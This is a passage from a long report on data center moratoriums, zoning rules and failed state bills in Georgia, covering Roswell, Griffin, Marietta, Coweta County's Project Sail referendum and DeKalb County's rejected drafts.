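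A procedural mistake had much worse consequences in Bartow County, northwest of Atlanta. In 1991 the state's highest court found the county's entire zoning ordinance invalid because the county had skipped a required step. That left no legal restrictions on land use, according to *Zoning Cases*, a digest of Georgia rulings, and a property owner was entitled to approval that the county had refused. The county adopted new zoning in 1993, but rights landowners had acquired during the gap were still in dispute in 2017, when the same court ruled that the 1993 provision on those rights was unconstitutional as applied to one landowner, according to Justia's *Southern States-Bartow County, Inc. v. Riverwood Farm* (2017). A defective text amendment in Roswell or Griffin would do less damage because the rest of the code would remain in force.

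Residents can also use the notice rules to challenge a decision that favors developers. Three residents of Effingham County sued in September 2026 over the zoning change that allowed data centers on industrial land. They say neither the planning board nor the county commission held the required hearing, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Residents Sue Over Data Center Zoning Change* (2026). They are asking the court to void the change but not to stop OpenAI's campus.

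### Whether a city can ban data centers

In its resolution, Griffin concedes that it can't ban data centers altogether. Fayetteville, about 20 miles away, has prohibited new ones in every zoning district since March 2026. No known Georgia appellate ruling addresses such a ban, so both positions are untested.

State law gives Fayetteville a reasonable argument that it can ban data centers citywide. The Georgia General Assembly defines zoning to include "the prohibition of other or different uses within such zones or districts," which arguably covers prohibiting data centers in every district. Some city charters go further, such as Adel's, which gives its council the power to "prohibit all businesses," though a charter cannot override the state constitution. Under a ban, owners can still build whatever else their district allows, so it is hard to argue that the city has taken all the value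 of their land.

Landowners can reply that zoning is supposed to sort uses among districts, not exclude a lawful business from all of them. They can also rely on *DeKalb County v. Townsend Associates*, which Savannah cites in its draft. Under that case's test, an owner can overturn zoning by proving that it causes a significant detriment and has no substantial relation to public health, safety or welfare. That argument would be strongest for a large industrial parcel far from homes, with enough power and a cooling system that uses little water.

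Landowners have a financial reason to sue. In Lamar County, south of Griffin, Amazon's cloud business bought about 985 acres for roughly $270 million, or about $274,000 an acre. An owner who can no longer sell at that kind of price has lost money, but Georgia courts generally require more than proof that land would be worth more under different zoning.

A ban is probably easier to defend in Roswell, where most sites have neighbors, than in a county with large industrial tracts. Griffin's concession would not bind a court, but a developer would quote it if the city later reversed its position. The same arguments apply to a code that excludes data centers only by failing to list them. Roswell's code effectively banned data centers before the moratorium, but the city had no study to justify the ban. The April report would therefore be useful evidence even if the council prohibited them.

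Hexa Builders is already challenging a ban in New Jersey. It sued Monroe Township for $300 million after officials denied its application for a million-square-foot data center and a warehouse, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A South Jersey town banned data centers* (2026). The suit alleges violations of equal protection and free speech, and it had moved to federal court by July.

Coweta County, southwest of Atlanta, could produce a Georgia case. On January 12, 2027, its voters will decide whether to prohibit data centers throughout the unincorporated county, even on industrial land. According to *Will Coweta Outlaw All Data Centers?* (White-Stevens, 2026), a probate judge declared the citizens' petition for the vote valid on November 23 and dismissed an objection by the developer Atlas Development. The judge relied on a 2023 Georgia Supreme Court decision that parties have no standing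 to object to such petitions in probate court, and did not decide whether the ban would be legal. The petition relies on a provision of the state constitution for county governments, so residents of Roswell or Griffin could not simply copy it for city zoning.

### How long a pause can last

No Georgia court has set a maximum length for a moratorium. In the Roswell billboard case, the court accepted one of about a month and cited a Minnesota ruling against a nine-year hold on a building permit. Forsyth County's moratorium was to last 120 days, but Carson applied on its 29th day and challenged the procedure, so the case is weak evidence that any particular length is reasonable.

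Federal law allows considerably more time. In 2002 the US Supreme Court held that moratoriums at Lake Tahoe lasting from 1981 to 1984 were not automatically a taking of property, as the California planning publication CP&DR reported. Landowners had argued that governments could otherwise keep delaying them with one "temporary" measure after another. Under the ruling, landowners could still win on the facts of a particular case, and the court suggested that a moratorium of more than a year deserves special skepticism.

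Some Georgia state senators wanted a much shorter limit. Senate Bill 611 of 2026, the *Georgia Landowners Protection Act*, would have capped moratoriums at 90 days and barred a city from renewing a zoning moratorium for a year. It would also have required 45 days' notice, with evidence that the pause was needed, and let owners sue for lost value and carrying costs if a moratorium ran past 90 days. Its sponsors accepted that planning may require a temporary pause but objected to successive extensions. They were mainly concerned about the cost of housing.

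By September 20, Roswell's moratorium had run 161 days past the bill's limit, and an owner with a $10 million loan at 8% would have paid about $353,000 in interest over those days. But the bill's notice period would have given developers six weeks to file before a pause began, and its limit would have ended Roswell's moratorium before the Planning Commission had finished with the new rules.

The last recorded action on SB 611 was in a Senate committee on March 3, according to LegiList's *SB 611* (2026), and the legislature adjourned on April 2. An earlier bill, the Georgia General Assembly's *Housing Regulation Transparency Act* of 2023, proposed a 180-day limit. That limit had evidently not become law, because SB 611 would have added its cap at the same place in the statute.

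Without a fixed limit on how long a moratorium can last, a city's best defense is evidence that it is using the time to work on new rules. Six months of research, drafting and advertised hearings should be fairly easy to justify, and a year may be defensible if the work is difficult. An indefinite pause, such as the one Decatur County in southwest Georgia adopted in April 2026, is much harder to call temporary. Roswell's council had a staff report and an amendment before the Planning Commission when it voted for its June extension. Another extension would be harder to defend if the amendment had made no progress since then.

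## How moratoriums spread across metro Atlanta and a statewide pause failed

Douglas County, in western metro Atlanta, adopted the region's first data center moratorium in March 2025, ten months before Roswell and Griffin voted. The county already had one of the area's highest concentrations of data centers, according to CoStar News' *Suburban Atlanta county halts data center approvals to review impacts* (2025), and officials wanted to examine the effects on power, water, sewers and quality of life. Georgia CEO's *$17B Data Center Proposal in Coweta County is Latest to Prompt Moratorium* (2025) reported that Coweta County followed in May.

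The table shows the initial period of each moratorium, excluding extensions. All the places listed are in metro Atlanta as the federal government defines it, except Troup County and its seat, LaGrange, which are near the Alabama line.

| Government | Start | First period | Project at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas County | March 2025 | 90 days | Several pending |
| Coweta County | May 2025 | 180 days | Pending |
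| DeKalb County | June 2025 | 100 days | Pending |
| Clayton County | September 3, 2025 | To December 31 | Two recently approved |
| Social Circle | September 15, 2025 | 90 days | Several pending |
| Troup County (outside) | September 16, 2025 | 90 days | Proposed, no application |
| LaGrange (outside) | September 23, 2025 | 180 days | One approved |
| Covington | January 5, 2026 | 180 days | Annexation requests |
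| Roswell | January 12, 2026 | 90 days | None known |
| Griffin | January 13, 2026 | 180 days | No application known |
| Fayetteville | January 29, 2026 | 90 days | Pending |
| Cobb County | February 24, 2026 | 180 days | None identified |
| Milton | June 15, 2026 | 30 days | None |
| Marietta | July 8, 2026 | To December 31 | One pending, exempted |
| Cherokee County | July 2026 | 30 days | None |

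Many of these governments extended their moratoriums. Clayton County extended its moratorium to June 29, 2026, and Rockdale County, east of Atlanta, extended one that also covered battery storage to September 8, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *New data center applications paused in Rockdale County*. By late April 2026, *Georgia Moratoria* listed 24 moratoriums statewide, including some that had ended. The law firm Thompson Hine's *Freeze Study Regulate Repeat Georgias Data Center Cycle and Whats Coming Elsewhere* (2026) cited a June 5 count showing that 34 of Georgia's 159 counties, along with 23 cities, had drafted zoning language for data centers since the start of 2025.

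### Atlanta's zoning limits

The City of Atlanta restricted data centers through permanent zoning rules, and there is no record of it adopting a moratorium. WSB-TV grouped the city with Coweta and Douglas counties in a report on DeKalb's moratorium, but described Atlanta's measure as a construction ban on the Beltline, a loop of trails around the city's center. The council also prohibited new data centers within half a mile of transit stations, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Troup County's 90-day pause on data centers* (2025).

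In June 2025 the council also voted to require special-use permits. The Georgia Virtue's *Atlanta the latest to hit the brakes on data centers* reported that applicants would have to provide plans for water and energy use, a study of the effect on transmission lines and a plan for replacing trees. Together, the measures banned data centers in most of the city, according to a headline in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (AJC). Developers could still apply to build on the remaining land, which a moratorium would have prevented.

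### What drove the spread

All seven governments in the table that acted in 2025 had a data center project in mind. Douglas County commissioners voted 4–1 for a moratorium. Amy McCoy, a real estate agent who had helped arrange one of the first data centers there, said in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Douglas County imposes 90-day halt on data centers* that she regretted it: "Next thing you know, I have 12 in my backyard." Commissioner Martin Raxton wanted to check whether data centers fit the county's long-range plan.

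A moratorium adopted in response to a project often comes too late to stop it. Social Circle, about 45 miles east of Atlanta, faced a string of requests for annexations, rezonings and special-use permits, but its moratorium covered only new applications. In November 2025, two months after the moratorium began, the council approved a 1.5-million-square-foot data center on 151 acres in a series of 2–1 votes, according to The Covington News' *Social Circle extends moratorium on new data center applications*. LaGrange likewise exempted a data center it had already approved on Pegasus Parkway, WSB-TV (2025) reported.

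Troup County is a borderline case. Developers had proposed Project West, a $9.7 billion campus of nearly 600 MW near LaGrange, but officials told WSB-TV that they had no pending applications and were acting in advance.

The pattern changed in 2026. Of the eight governments in the table that acted that year, only Covington, Fayetteville and Marietta are known to have had requests before them. Projects therefore explain the first moratoriums better than their later spread.

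Residents usually organize against a particular building, so their opposition is hard to separate from the projects. Opposition clearly mattered in Clayton County, where Vice Chair Alaina Reaves told WSB-TV that her office had received numerous calls and emails about data centers. In places without a proposal, officials more often said they were not ready. Pike County Commissioner James Jenkins, who moved for a moratorium in September 2025, said people "just don't understand" data centers yet, according to GPB's *Wave of data center ordinances sweep through Ga. counties* (2025).

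A city might also worry that developers turned away next door will come to it. The order of the votes fits that explanation, since LaGrange acted a week after Troup County, and Marietta about four months after Cobb County, which surrounds it. A county's moratorium covers only unincorporated land, so a developer can sometimes escape it by asking a city to annex the site. By April 2026, the City of Forsyth had annexed the site of a proposed campus that had helped prompt a moratorium in Monroe County, near Macon. But none of the officials quoted in coverage of these votes named diverted projects as their reason, so the evidence for this motive is circumstantial.

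The evidence of imitation is better. Griffin's resolution cited the many Georgia cities and counties that had imposed moratoriums while they wrote zoning rules, WSB-TV reported. In southwest Georgia, Terrell County adopted a six-month moratorium after neighboring Lee County did, although no developer had filed a proposal, according to The Albany Herald's *Following Lee's lead, Terrell County hits pause on data centers*.

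Several moratoriums also share some legal wording. Troup County stopped applications for special land use permits, rezonings, land disturbance permits, building permits, business licenses and certificates of occupancy. DeKalb County listed the same six items in the same order when it extended its moratorium in December 2025. LaGrange listed them with the first two reversed, and Milton's 2026 list included all six. Troup and DeKalb also gave staff almost the same task, to study the effects on the "health, safety, and welfare" of residents and businesses.

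DeKalb's December text is later than Troup's, so the matching language doesn't show which county copied the other. Both could have borrowed from DeKalb's original resolution in June, or from an older template for some other land use. Milton's city attorney, Ken Jarrard, told the council that pausing applications was "a very common sort of thing," according to the City of Milton. A ready-made resolution makes a moratorium easy and quick to adopt, which helps explain why places with no projects pending adopted one. Publicity about projects elsewhere is the most likely reason they chose data centers.

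### Two bills for a statewide pause

State lawmakers took up data centers in January 2026, the same month Roswell and Griffin voted on their moratoriums. The Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1012* (2026) would have barred every city and county from issuing permits, licenses or certificates for building a data center of any size until March 1, 2027.

The bill's lead sponsor was Ruwa Romman, a Democrat from Duluth who was running for governor. PRIA's bill tracker, *Local government; construction or development of new data centers*, lists three other Democrats, Mary Oliver, Spencer Frye and Gabriel Sanchez, and one Republican, Jordan Ridley. "We're not saying we don't want data centers," Romman said. She told The Atlanta Voice that governments needed time to write regulations before data centers permanently changed the landscape. The pause would also have given Georgians a chance to vote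 in November for members of the Public Service Commission.

The bill exempted permits issued before July 1, 2026. Even if the governor had signed it in the spring, local governments could apparently have kept issuing permits until then, giving developers months to rush their projects through approval. The full pause would have lasted 243 days, eight fewer than Roswell's moratorium had run by September 20.

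Under a statewide pause, no Georgia city would have had to fear projects diverted from its neighbors. The pause would also have overruled local officials who wanted data centers, and some developers would probably have gone to other states. Romman said the Georgia Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill before meeting with Romman. Inside Climate News' *Bills to Protect Ratepayers From Data Centers Fail in Georgia Legislature* gave the bill little chance in a heavily Republican legislature. The bill never left the House Governmental Affairs Committee, and its last recorded action was on January 28, according to LegiList's *HB 1012* (2026).

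Derrick Jackson, another Democrat running for governor, sponsored the Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1059* (2026) with four other representatives. It would have imposed a temporary halt and created a commission to assess the effects of data centers, but it didn't become law either.

### The fight over the sales tax exemption

Bills to end the industry's tax break got further, partly because they would have raised money for tax cuts that Republicans wanted. Georgia has two exemptions that data centers can use. One is for large data centers and runs through 2031. The other covers bulk purchases of computer equipment by companies in several industries and runs through 2028.

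That overlap weakened Senate Bill 408, which would have ended the data center exemption on January 1, 2027, five years early. The Georgia Office of Planning and Budget's *Fiscal Note for Senate Bill 408* (2026) estimated that 82.4% of the affected purchases would still qualify for the equipment exemption. Of the roughly $19 billion in equipment data centers were expected to buy in 2027, only $3.4 billion would have become taxable. The state would have gained $47 million to $67 million in fiscal year 2027 and $601 million to $859 million in 2030, after the second exemption expired. The lower figures assume that ending the tax break would reduce the affected activity by 30%.

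The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 410* (2026) would have addressed the overlap by ending new certificates under both exemptions, while letting companies that already held certificates keep using them. Its sponsor, Matt Brass, a Republican from Newnan, had voted for the data center exemption in 2018. He lived near Project Sail, a proposed campus in Coweta County, and said local opposition "probably flipped me 100% on the issue," according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break* (2026). He argued that companies would still come to Georgia without the subsidy.

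The Senate passed the bill 32–21 on March 6. Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Break Survives Georgia Income, Property Tax Push* (2026) reported that supporters hoped to use the revenue for tax relief, but the repeal failed when the House settled the final tax package without changing the data center exemption. Governor Brian Kemp had vetoed an earlier repeal in 2024, saying it would undermine investments companies had already made.

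Opponents made two main arguments. Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition said a repeal would have signaled that "Georgia is closed for business." Kenny Mullins, who leads a council of construction unions, said ending the exemption before 2032 would break a promise to companies and workers. His argument is weaker against SB 410, which protected existing certificates, than against SB 408, which would have moved the end date for everyone.

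Estimates of the exemption's annual cost range from $474 million to $2.5 billion, mostly because they count different things. The lower figure is the state tax given up in 2025 under the data center exemption alone. The higher figure is for fiscal year 2026, includes local tax, and appears to cover the equipment exemption as well. AJC's *DATA SURGE* (2026) also combined the two exemptions in its totals. The Carl Vinson study projected that the data center exemption would cost $625 million in state tax in 2026. Adding local tax, which averages 3.49% on top of the state's 4%, would bring that to about $1.2 billion. Most of the rest of the $2.5 billion probably comes from the equipment exemption.

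The benefits are smaller than the state first reported. In January 2026 its auditors cut their estimate of construction jobs from 28,350 to 8,505, according to GPB's *Error in state auditors data center review inflated job production* (2026), and reduced operations jobs by a similar proportion. The revised figures probably count only the jobs that Georgia would not have had without its sales tax exemption, although GPB described them as the number of jobs data centers had actually produced. The new construction figure is exactly 30% of the old one, and 30% is also the share of construction that the study attributed to the exemption. If the revised figures do count only those additional jobs, the state gave up about $47,000 in sales tax in 2025 for each one, and most of them were in construction.

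The 30% estimate was down from 2022, when the same university attributed 90% of Georgia's data center activity to the exemption, according to The Georgia Virtue's *Senate passes data center bill that would end $2.5B tax breaks*. The lower figure suggests that most of this activity would have come to Georgia without the exemption, so repeal looks like less of a threat to the industry than it would have under the 2022 estimate.

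### House Bill 1063 and the cost of power

House Bill 1063 would have required electric utilities and new data centers to sign contracts that protect other customers from the costs of serving the data centers. Its sponsor, Republican Brad Thomas of Holly Springs, said the bill would make permanent the protections that the Public Service Commission adopted in 2025. The House passed it 159–5 in February, according to Capitol Beat's *Bill limiting data center costs from being passed on to residents clears* (2026).

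Romman said the bill "simply codifies the status quo." Stacey Evans, an Atlanta Democrat, objected that the commission could still raise rates in response to demand from data centers. Both were largely right about the bill's immediate effect. Its advantage was durability, because a future commission can rewrite its own rule but not repeal a statute.

Senator Chuck Hufstetler's Senate Bill 34 originally would have prohibited Georgia Power from charging residential customers for any costs tied to data centers. Georgia Power and the Data Center Coalition opposed it, and a committee replaced its text with language they preferred, according to AJC's *Georgia lawmakers leave data center tax breaks intact punt on energy costs* (2026). The Current (2026) reported that the Senate abruptly adjourned when Hufstetler found enough votes to restore the original text.

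Brass objected that SB 34 would have drawn lawmakers into setting rates, which is the commission's job. A new power plant serves every customer on the grid, so someone has to decide how much of its cost is "tied to" data centers, and regulators usually do that in a rate case. Hufstetler worried about plants built for data centers that never arrive. Elena Parent, an Atlanta Democrat, raised a similar concern about tenants that leave early, since customers usually pay for a power plant over decades, according to AJC's *Georgia Legislature takes aim at data center tax breaks on Crossover Day* (2026).

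Georgia Power replied that, under the commission's rules, "large energy users pay more so you pay less." It has promised that revenue from large customers will put $8.50 a month of "downward pressure" on a typical household's bill starting in 2029. The AJC pointed out that a bill can still rise under that promise, but by less than it otherwise would.

HB 1063 died in the Senate even though senators had passed similar contract requirements in SB 410. Both chambers had voted to put some version of the commission's rule into law, but the Senate had attached its version to a tax repeal that the House wouldn't accept. The legislature also failed to pass bills to make data centers disclose their water and electricity use and to stop local governments from signing nondisclosure agreements about those figures.

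The session ended in early April without lawmakers passing any of the main data center bills, and local governments continued to act on their own. On April 7, Athens-Clarke County adopted new rules and asked its planning commission to draft more, including a 500-foot setback from every property line, according to Grady Newsource's *Athens Mayor, Commissioners To Decide Future Of Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

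### The case made by a mayor who wants one

Grantville, a city of about 3,000 people in Coweta County, had the same gap in its code as Roswell and Griffin but did not adopt a moratorium. On December 15, 2025, its council voted 4–1 to add data centers to certain zoning districts as a special use, so each project would need council approval. GPB reported that Mayor Richard Proctor, who had worked in technology and telecommunications, called data centers a "crown jewel" of development.

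Proctor first points to the city's finances. Grantville has struggled to grow since it lost its mill, and its annual budget is $4.6 million. One possible site covers 196 acres that the city had already zoned for industry, and Proctor said nobody lives near it. The city could also earn money by selling electricity. MEAG Power, which supplies both Grantville and Griffin, estimated in a study that a substation would cost $123 million, and Proctor said a developer or tenant would pay for it.

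Proctor roughly estimated that a $1 billion building would bring in $40 million in tax benefits plus $15 million from property tax rates. That is almost certainly too high for the city alone. A city rate of 5 mills on 40% of the building's value would raise $2 million a year. Even that would be more than 40% of Grantville's budget. The same building would matter much less to Roswell, which has about 30 times as many people.

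Councilwoman Dee Berry, who cast the dissenting vote, worried about generator noise and who would get priority in a water shortage. She also suggested requiring a surety bond, a financial guarantee, in case the promised taxes did not come in. Such a bond would be a useful test of a developer's forecast, since a company confident in its numbers should accept one more readily. Grantville had no developer ready to build when it changed its code.

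### Summer 2026 and Marietta's extension

More governments acted over the summer, several of them planning a short moratorium followed by a longer one. Milton adopted a 30-day moratorium in June. On July 6 it approved a short extension so it could advertise a hearing on a further extension of up to 180 days, according to the City of Milton's *Council set to vote on another extension of data center moratorium* (2026). The council was due to vote on July 20, but the result is unconfirmed. Cherokee County adopted a 30-day moratorium in July and added 180 days in August, according to WSB-TV's *Data center moratorium more than doubled after metro Atlanta commission vote* (2026). Walker County (2026), in the state's northwestern corner, planned the same sequence.

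On the coast, Savannah paused large data centers in late August, after the backlash to OpenAI's campus in neighboring Effingham County. The mayor asked whether the city was ready for "the proposals that will come tomorrow" (Magtoto, 2026, *Savannah puts data centers on ice*). In October the Sierra Club (2026) renewed the call for a statewide moratorium until Georgia set certain safeguards.

In Marietta, the seat of Cobb County, Prime Storage proposed turning about 40% of an existing storage building into an 18 MW data center, a project much like the ones that seem plausible in Roswell. On July 8 the council unanimously adopted a moratorium through December 31 but exempted that application, then voted 7–0 to postpone a decision on it. The company offered closed-loop cooling and noise limits of 60 decibels by day and 50 at night, according to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Marietta City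 Council tables approval of new data center* (2026). The nighttime limit matches the one Roswell's staff had recommended.

Sam Foster, who ran for mayor in 2025, suspected that the developer had chosen a small project to avoid a backlash and make way for more. Mayor Steve Tumlin said Marietta's electric utility cannot supply more than 20 MW to a project, which would limit the size of later ones. Like Griffin, Marietta sells electricity through its own utility, and Chuck Clay, a lawyer for Prime Storage, argued that the data center would earn the city millions of dollars. The city later approved the project.

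On the morning of November 12, 95.5 WSB's *As Georgia communities restrict data centers, one city considers lifting its ban* (2026) reported that the Marietta council might end its moratorium that evening. A proposed amendment would have limited data centers to heavily industrial areas and required a special permit for each one. Tumlin expected the permit to make approval harder, because developers would have to prove that they wouldn't endanger nearby homes or hotels.

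That evening, Marietta's council instead postponed the amendment and voted unanimously to extend the moratorium through December 31, 2027, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta city extends data center moratorium through end of 2027* (2026). Counting from July 2026, the moratorium will have lasted almost 18 months by then, more than twice as long as Roswell's had by September 20. Marietta already had a draft of its new rules, so it may find the extra year harder to justify in court than a city still doing its research.

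## How pauses ended in Coweta County, DeKalb County and Fayetteville

Coweta County, DeKalb County and Fayetteville all stopped taking data center applications with particular projects in mind. Coweta wrote rules and then approved one of the largest data center campuses in Georgia. DeKalb went through four drafts of its rules and adopted none of them. Fayetteville banned new data centers five weeks into its moratorium.

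| | Coweta County | DeKalb County | Fayetteville |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Project Sail and Project Peach | Proposed campus in Ellenwood | Crow Holdings proposal on Highway 85 |
| Start | May 6, 2025 | June 25, 2025 | January 29, 2026 |
| Length | 180 days, apparently extended to December | 462 days to September 30, 2026 | 35 days of a planned 90 |
| Rules drafted | Standards for data centers in industrial districts | Size classes, distances and special permits | Prohibition in every district |
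| Result | Adopted 4–1, December 16, 2025 | Rejected unanimously, June 23, 2026 | In force by March 5, 2026 |
| Effect on projects | Project Sail approved 3–2, now facing a referendum | No known decision on the campus | Crow Holdings withdrew its appeal |

### Coweta County's ordinance and Project Sail

Project Sail, a planned $17 billion data center campus needing about 900 MW, became public on New Year's Eve 2024 through a filing for state infrastructure review. The site was wooded land near Newnan, roughly 45 miles southwest of downtown Atlanta. At first the only company attached to the project was Atlas Development, a little-known firm that specializes in getting land rezoned, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Coweta votes to turn this 800-acre forest into $17B data center campus* (2026). Prologis, the world's largest industrial real estate investment trust, later emerged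 as the developer. A smaller proposal, Project Peach, involved about $1 billion and 320 acres.

The county commission adopted its moratorium weeks after approving another data center, WSB-TV reported. Commissioners worried that the county had no detailed guidelines for judging such proposals. Bill McKenzie, one of the five commissioners, said he wasn't against data centers but wanted them "in the right place," apparently meaning industrial land.

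A draft ordinance came up for a vote on August 19. Residents overflowed the chamber, and the commissioners unanimously postponed the decision, according to DeSmog's *Georgia County Puts Off Key Data Center Vote After Public Backlash*. Critics of the campus said industry lobbying had weakened the draft.

There is stronger evidence that Prologis had access to county officials than that it changed the rules. Public records described in DeSmog's *Behind Closed Doors, Georgia County Rewrote Data Center Rules* (2025) show the company seeking support for its project through meetings and emails with officials. Michael Fouts, the county administrator who coordinated the drafting, replied that developers never met with the county about the ordinance, though they may have met with staff about their own project. Prologis called its contacts customary, according to DeSmog's *How Data Center Developers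 Staked Their Claim in Rural Georgia* (2026). These accounts are compatible, because a company can influence the people writing the rules by explaining its project to them, even if it proposes no wording.

The commission adopted the ordinance on December 16 with only McKenzie opposed, 224 days after the moratorium began. *Georgia Moratoria* lists the moratorium as expiring on November 3, but The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that it lasted until December and calls it "prolonged," so the county probably extended it. If not, Coweta had neither a moratorium nor new rules for six weeks.

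The October draft allowed data centers only in light industrial and industrial districts and set rules for buffers, design, noise, lighting, traffic and utility capacity, GPB reported. The final ordinance covers noise, land and water use, and building design, according to WSB-TV. One resident complained that large facilities would be only a football field away from homes, 95.5 WSB reported. That distance matches the 300-foot setback from homes that Atlas had pointed to in DeSmog's *Data Center Lobbyists Clear the Way for Mega-Projects in Rural Georgia* (2025). Another resident objected to an increase in building height from 60 to 70 feet.

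### What the ordinance changed about the project

The county reviewed Project Sail under the new ordinance, and the biggest apparent obstacle was the rule confining data centers to industrial land. The site's 829 acres were in a Rural Conservation district, and the county's 2021 comprehensive plan labeled the area "Rural Places." Atlas asked the county to rezone the land to Industrial, and the commission agreed. The rule did not prevent this because a majority of commissioners can rezone farmland for industrial use.

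The distance rule was easy to meet on a site this large. If the land were square, a 300-foot strip along every side would leave about 670 acres. The developer planned to build on about 20% of the property, or 166 acres, according to The Citizen's *Coweta Commissioners Approve Project Sail Data Center in 3–2 Vote*.

The planned campus shrank from the 13 buildings FOX 5 Atlanta described in 2025 to the nine the commission approved. Floor area apparently fell by about 11%, from 4.9 million square feet (Hansen, 2026, *Voters force referendum in effort to stop $17B 'Project Sail' data center*) to 4.34 million. None of the coverage attributes the reduction to the ordinance, and expected electricity demand stayed at about 900 MW.

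The rezoning application gave a figure of up to 9 million gallons of water a day, DeSmog reported. At the national average for on-site use, a 900 MW campus would need about 2 million. The ordinance covers water use, but it is unclear whether it lowered the developer's figure. Residents still worried in the spring that the project would require more permits to take water from the Chattahoochee River.

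The county made many of its demands through 17 conditions on the rezoning. The developer must build two full-sized roundabouts on State Route 16, keep 300-foot buffers and protect a private cemetery, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Coweta County approves massive 'Project Sail' data center*. If the campus stops operating for 12 consecutive months, a decommissioning plan requires the land to return to its natural state. Prologis said it was open to that condition but wanted more detail. The detail matters because clearing nine empty buildings would be expensive, and a plan with no money set aside for the work would be of little use if the owner were insolvent.

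The need for the roundabouts depends on this site's traffic, so a countywide ordinance could hardly have specified them. The county could have negotiated them without a moratorium. The ordinance probably helped mainly by giving staff a standard set of questions to ask before negotiations began.

### The 3–2 vote and the referendum

McKenzie, by then identified as the commission's chairman, moved to deny the rezoning on April 7, 2026, because it conflicted with the 2021 comprehensive plan. Bob Blackburn seconded the motion, but it failed. Al Smith then moved to approve, Jeff Fisher seconded, and John Reidelbach cast the deciding vote. Planning staff had noted that the plan didn't anticipate the data center boom, which is a reason to update the plan but doesn't by itself explain why this site should become industrial.

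Commissioners who voted yes cited the tax revenue and the nearby power infrastructure, including Georgia Power's Plant Yates. Smith called the project a "no-brainer" and offered to stake his political career on it. Residents who worked in construction and real estate also spoke in favor. Opponents said the county would create an island of industry among homes and woods.

The tax forecast had already fallen by about 90%. Atlas projected more than $1 billion a year in local taxes. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found that figure to be an error, and Prologis later estimated about $100 million. A simple check would have caught the mistake. At Georgia's 40% assessment rate, a $17 billion campus would add at most about $6.8 billion to the tax base. Raising $1 billion from that would take a rate of about 147 mills, compared with about 15 mills for $100 million. The extra months of debate gave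 the public a much better estimate before the vote.

Opposition continued after the approval, and by April the group Citizens for Rural Coweta had collected nearly 8,000 signatures and raised more than $25,000. Three months later the vote had led to petitions and lawsuits, according to The Citizen's *Why Jeff Fisher Voted for the Project Sail Data Center*.

On October 16, residents filed a petition for a countywide vote. They needed valid signatures from 10% of registered voters, or 10,971 people. White-Stevens reported that by November 20, election officials had checked 11,551 signatures and accepted 11,065, which was 94 more than required, and still had more to review. On January 12, 2027, voters will decide whether to overturn the Project Sail rezoning and prohibit data centers throughout the unincorporated county.

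A yes vote would also remove the data center provisions from the county's zoning rules, according to 95.5 WSB's *Special election set for voters to decide on $17 billion Coweta County* (2026). It would therefore undo both the provisions the commission wrote during the moratorium and what it approved afterwards. Prologis might still claim a vested right if it had obtained permits by then. Grantville, which has its own zoning, could continue to consider data centers as a special use.

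The referendum would ban data centers even on land already zoned for industry, which goes further than some opponents' earlier arguments. In April, Steve Swope, a leader of Citizens for Rural Coweta, said Project Sail would probably have met less resistance on such land.

### DeKalb County's four drafts

DeKalb had only two data centers, one of 3,350 square feet and one of 88,000, according to DeKalb County (2026). The campus that prompted its moratorium, proposed by PCC-DeKalb in Ellenwood, would have about 1 million square feet on 95 acres, roughly 11 times as much space as those two combined. Concerns included diesel exhaust, water, stormwater, noise and electricity bills.

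The first 100 days ended in early October 2025, and DeKalb County extended the moratorium several times. By spring 2026 it was due to end on June 23. On June 9 the commissioners moved the end date to September 30, which would give officials and residents more time to review a final proposal, according to WSB-TV's *DeKalb County extends data center moratorium another 100 days* (2026).

County planners first proposed defining data centers, sorting them by size and setting standards for each class. They took the proposal to five community councils, groups of residents that advise the county on zoning. In August 2025, two councils voted to deny it and three voted to defer it. One of the councils that voted to deny it thought it regulated data centers too lightly. One that voted to defer it suggested better protection from noise, a ban on data centers near homes, solar power, rainwater collection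 and a simpler way to measure distances.

Those were mostly requests for a better ordinance. The planning commission agreed to wait, voting 9–0 in September to defer the proposal to November.

When the councils met again in October, one approved the proposal and four still wanted to defer it. One of the four had no final draft to review, and another wanted to wait for the final report. Planners were still revising the text on November 3, according to the date on a DeKalb County draft (2025). Three days later, the planning commission recommended approval 5–0, with one abstention.

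The county commission had another revision for its January 27, 2026 hearing, and planners produced a fourth draft by June that was stricter in most respects.

| Subject | January draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 to 99,999 square feet, in industrial districts | By right | Special permit |
| Maximum campus size | None stated | 1 million square feet |
| Distance from homes | 500 feet | 500 or 750 feet; accounts differ |
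| Distance from parks and trails | 500 feet | 750 feet |
| Cooling | Closed-loop only | Closed-loop, or another approved system that saves water |
| Sound measurement | Decibels | A-weighted and C-weighted decibels |

C-weighting counts low-frequency sound much more fully than A-weighting, so the June draft covered the low hum that ordinary noise limits can miss. The January draft capped sound at 65 decibels by day and 55 at night, limited generator tests to 10 hours a month, and barred generators from running more than 72 hours straight. The June draft loosened the cooling rule.

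The disagreement about distance matters for the Ellenwood site. DeKalb County's online summary, *Data Center Text Amendment*, lists 500 feet from residential land and 750 feet from parks. Williams (2026), in *DeKalb Commission votes against amendment that would regulate data centers*, reported that the distance from homes had increased to 750 feet. If the 95 acres formed a square with residential lots on every side, a 500-foot separation would leave about 25 acres for construction, and a 750-foot separation less than 7.

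The campus might therefore have been possible under one reading and nearly impossible under the other. Its size was also close to the proposed maximum. The county's summary refers to both "improved area" and disturbed area, so the limit apparently covered driveways and equipment yards as well as buildings. A one-story data center with 1 million square feet of floor space would have reached the limit before any paving. The January draft let commissioners reduce the required distance from homes when they granted a special permit, so the outcome would again have depended on their vote.

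### Why a year of study produced no rules

On the morning of June 23, at least a dozen residents spoke against the fourth draft and nobody spoke for it. Several said they hadn't had time to read it, since the county had published it less than a week earlier. The commissioners first voted to defer the decision until August 11. Late that afternoon, Mereda Davis Johnson and Robert Patrick moved to reconsider, and the commission unanimously rejected the amendment.

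Davis Johnson said only that she and the public both wanted a denial. Patrick gave no reason. Earlier that day, three other commissioners, Nicole Massiah, LaDena Bolton and Chakira Johnson, had supported amending the code, and there is no published explanation for why they changed their votes.

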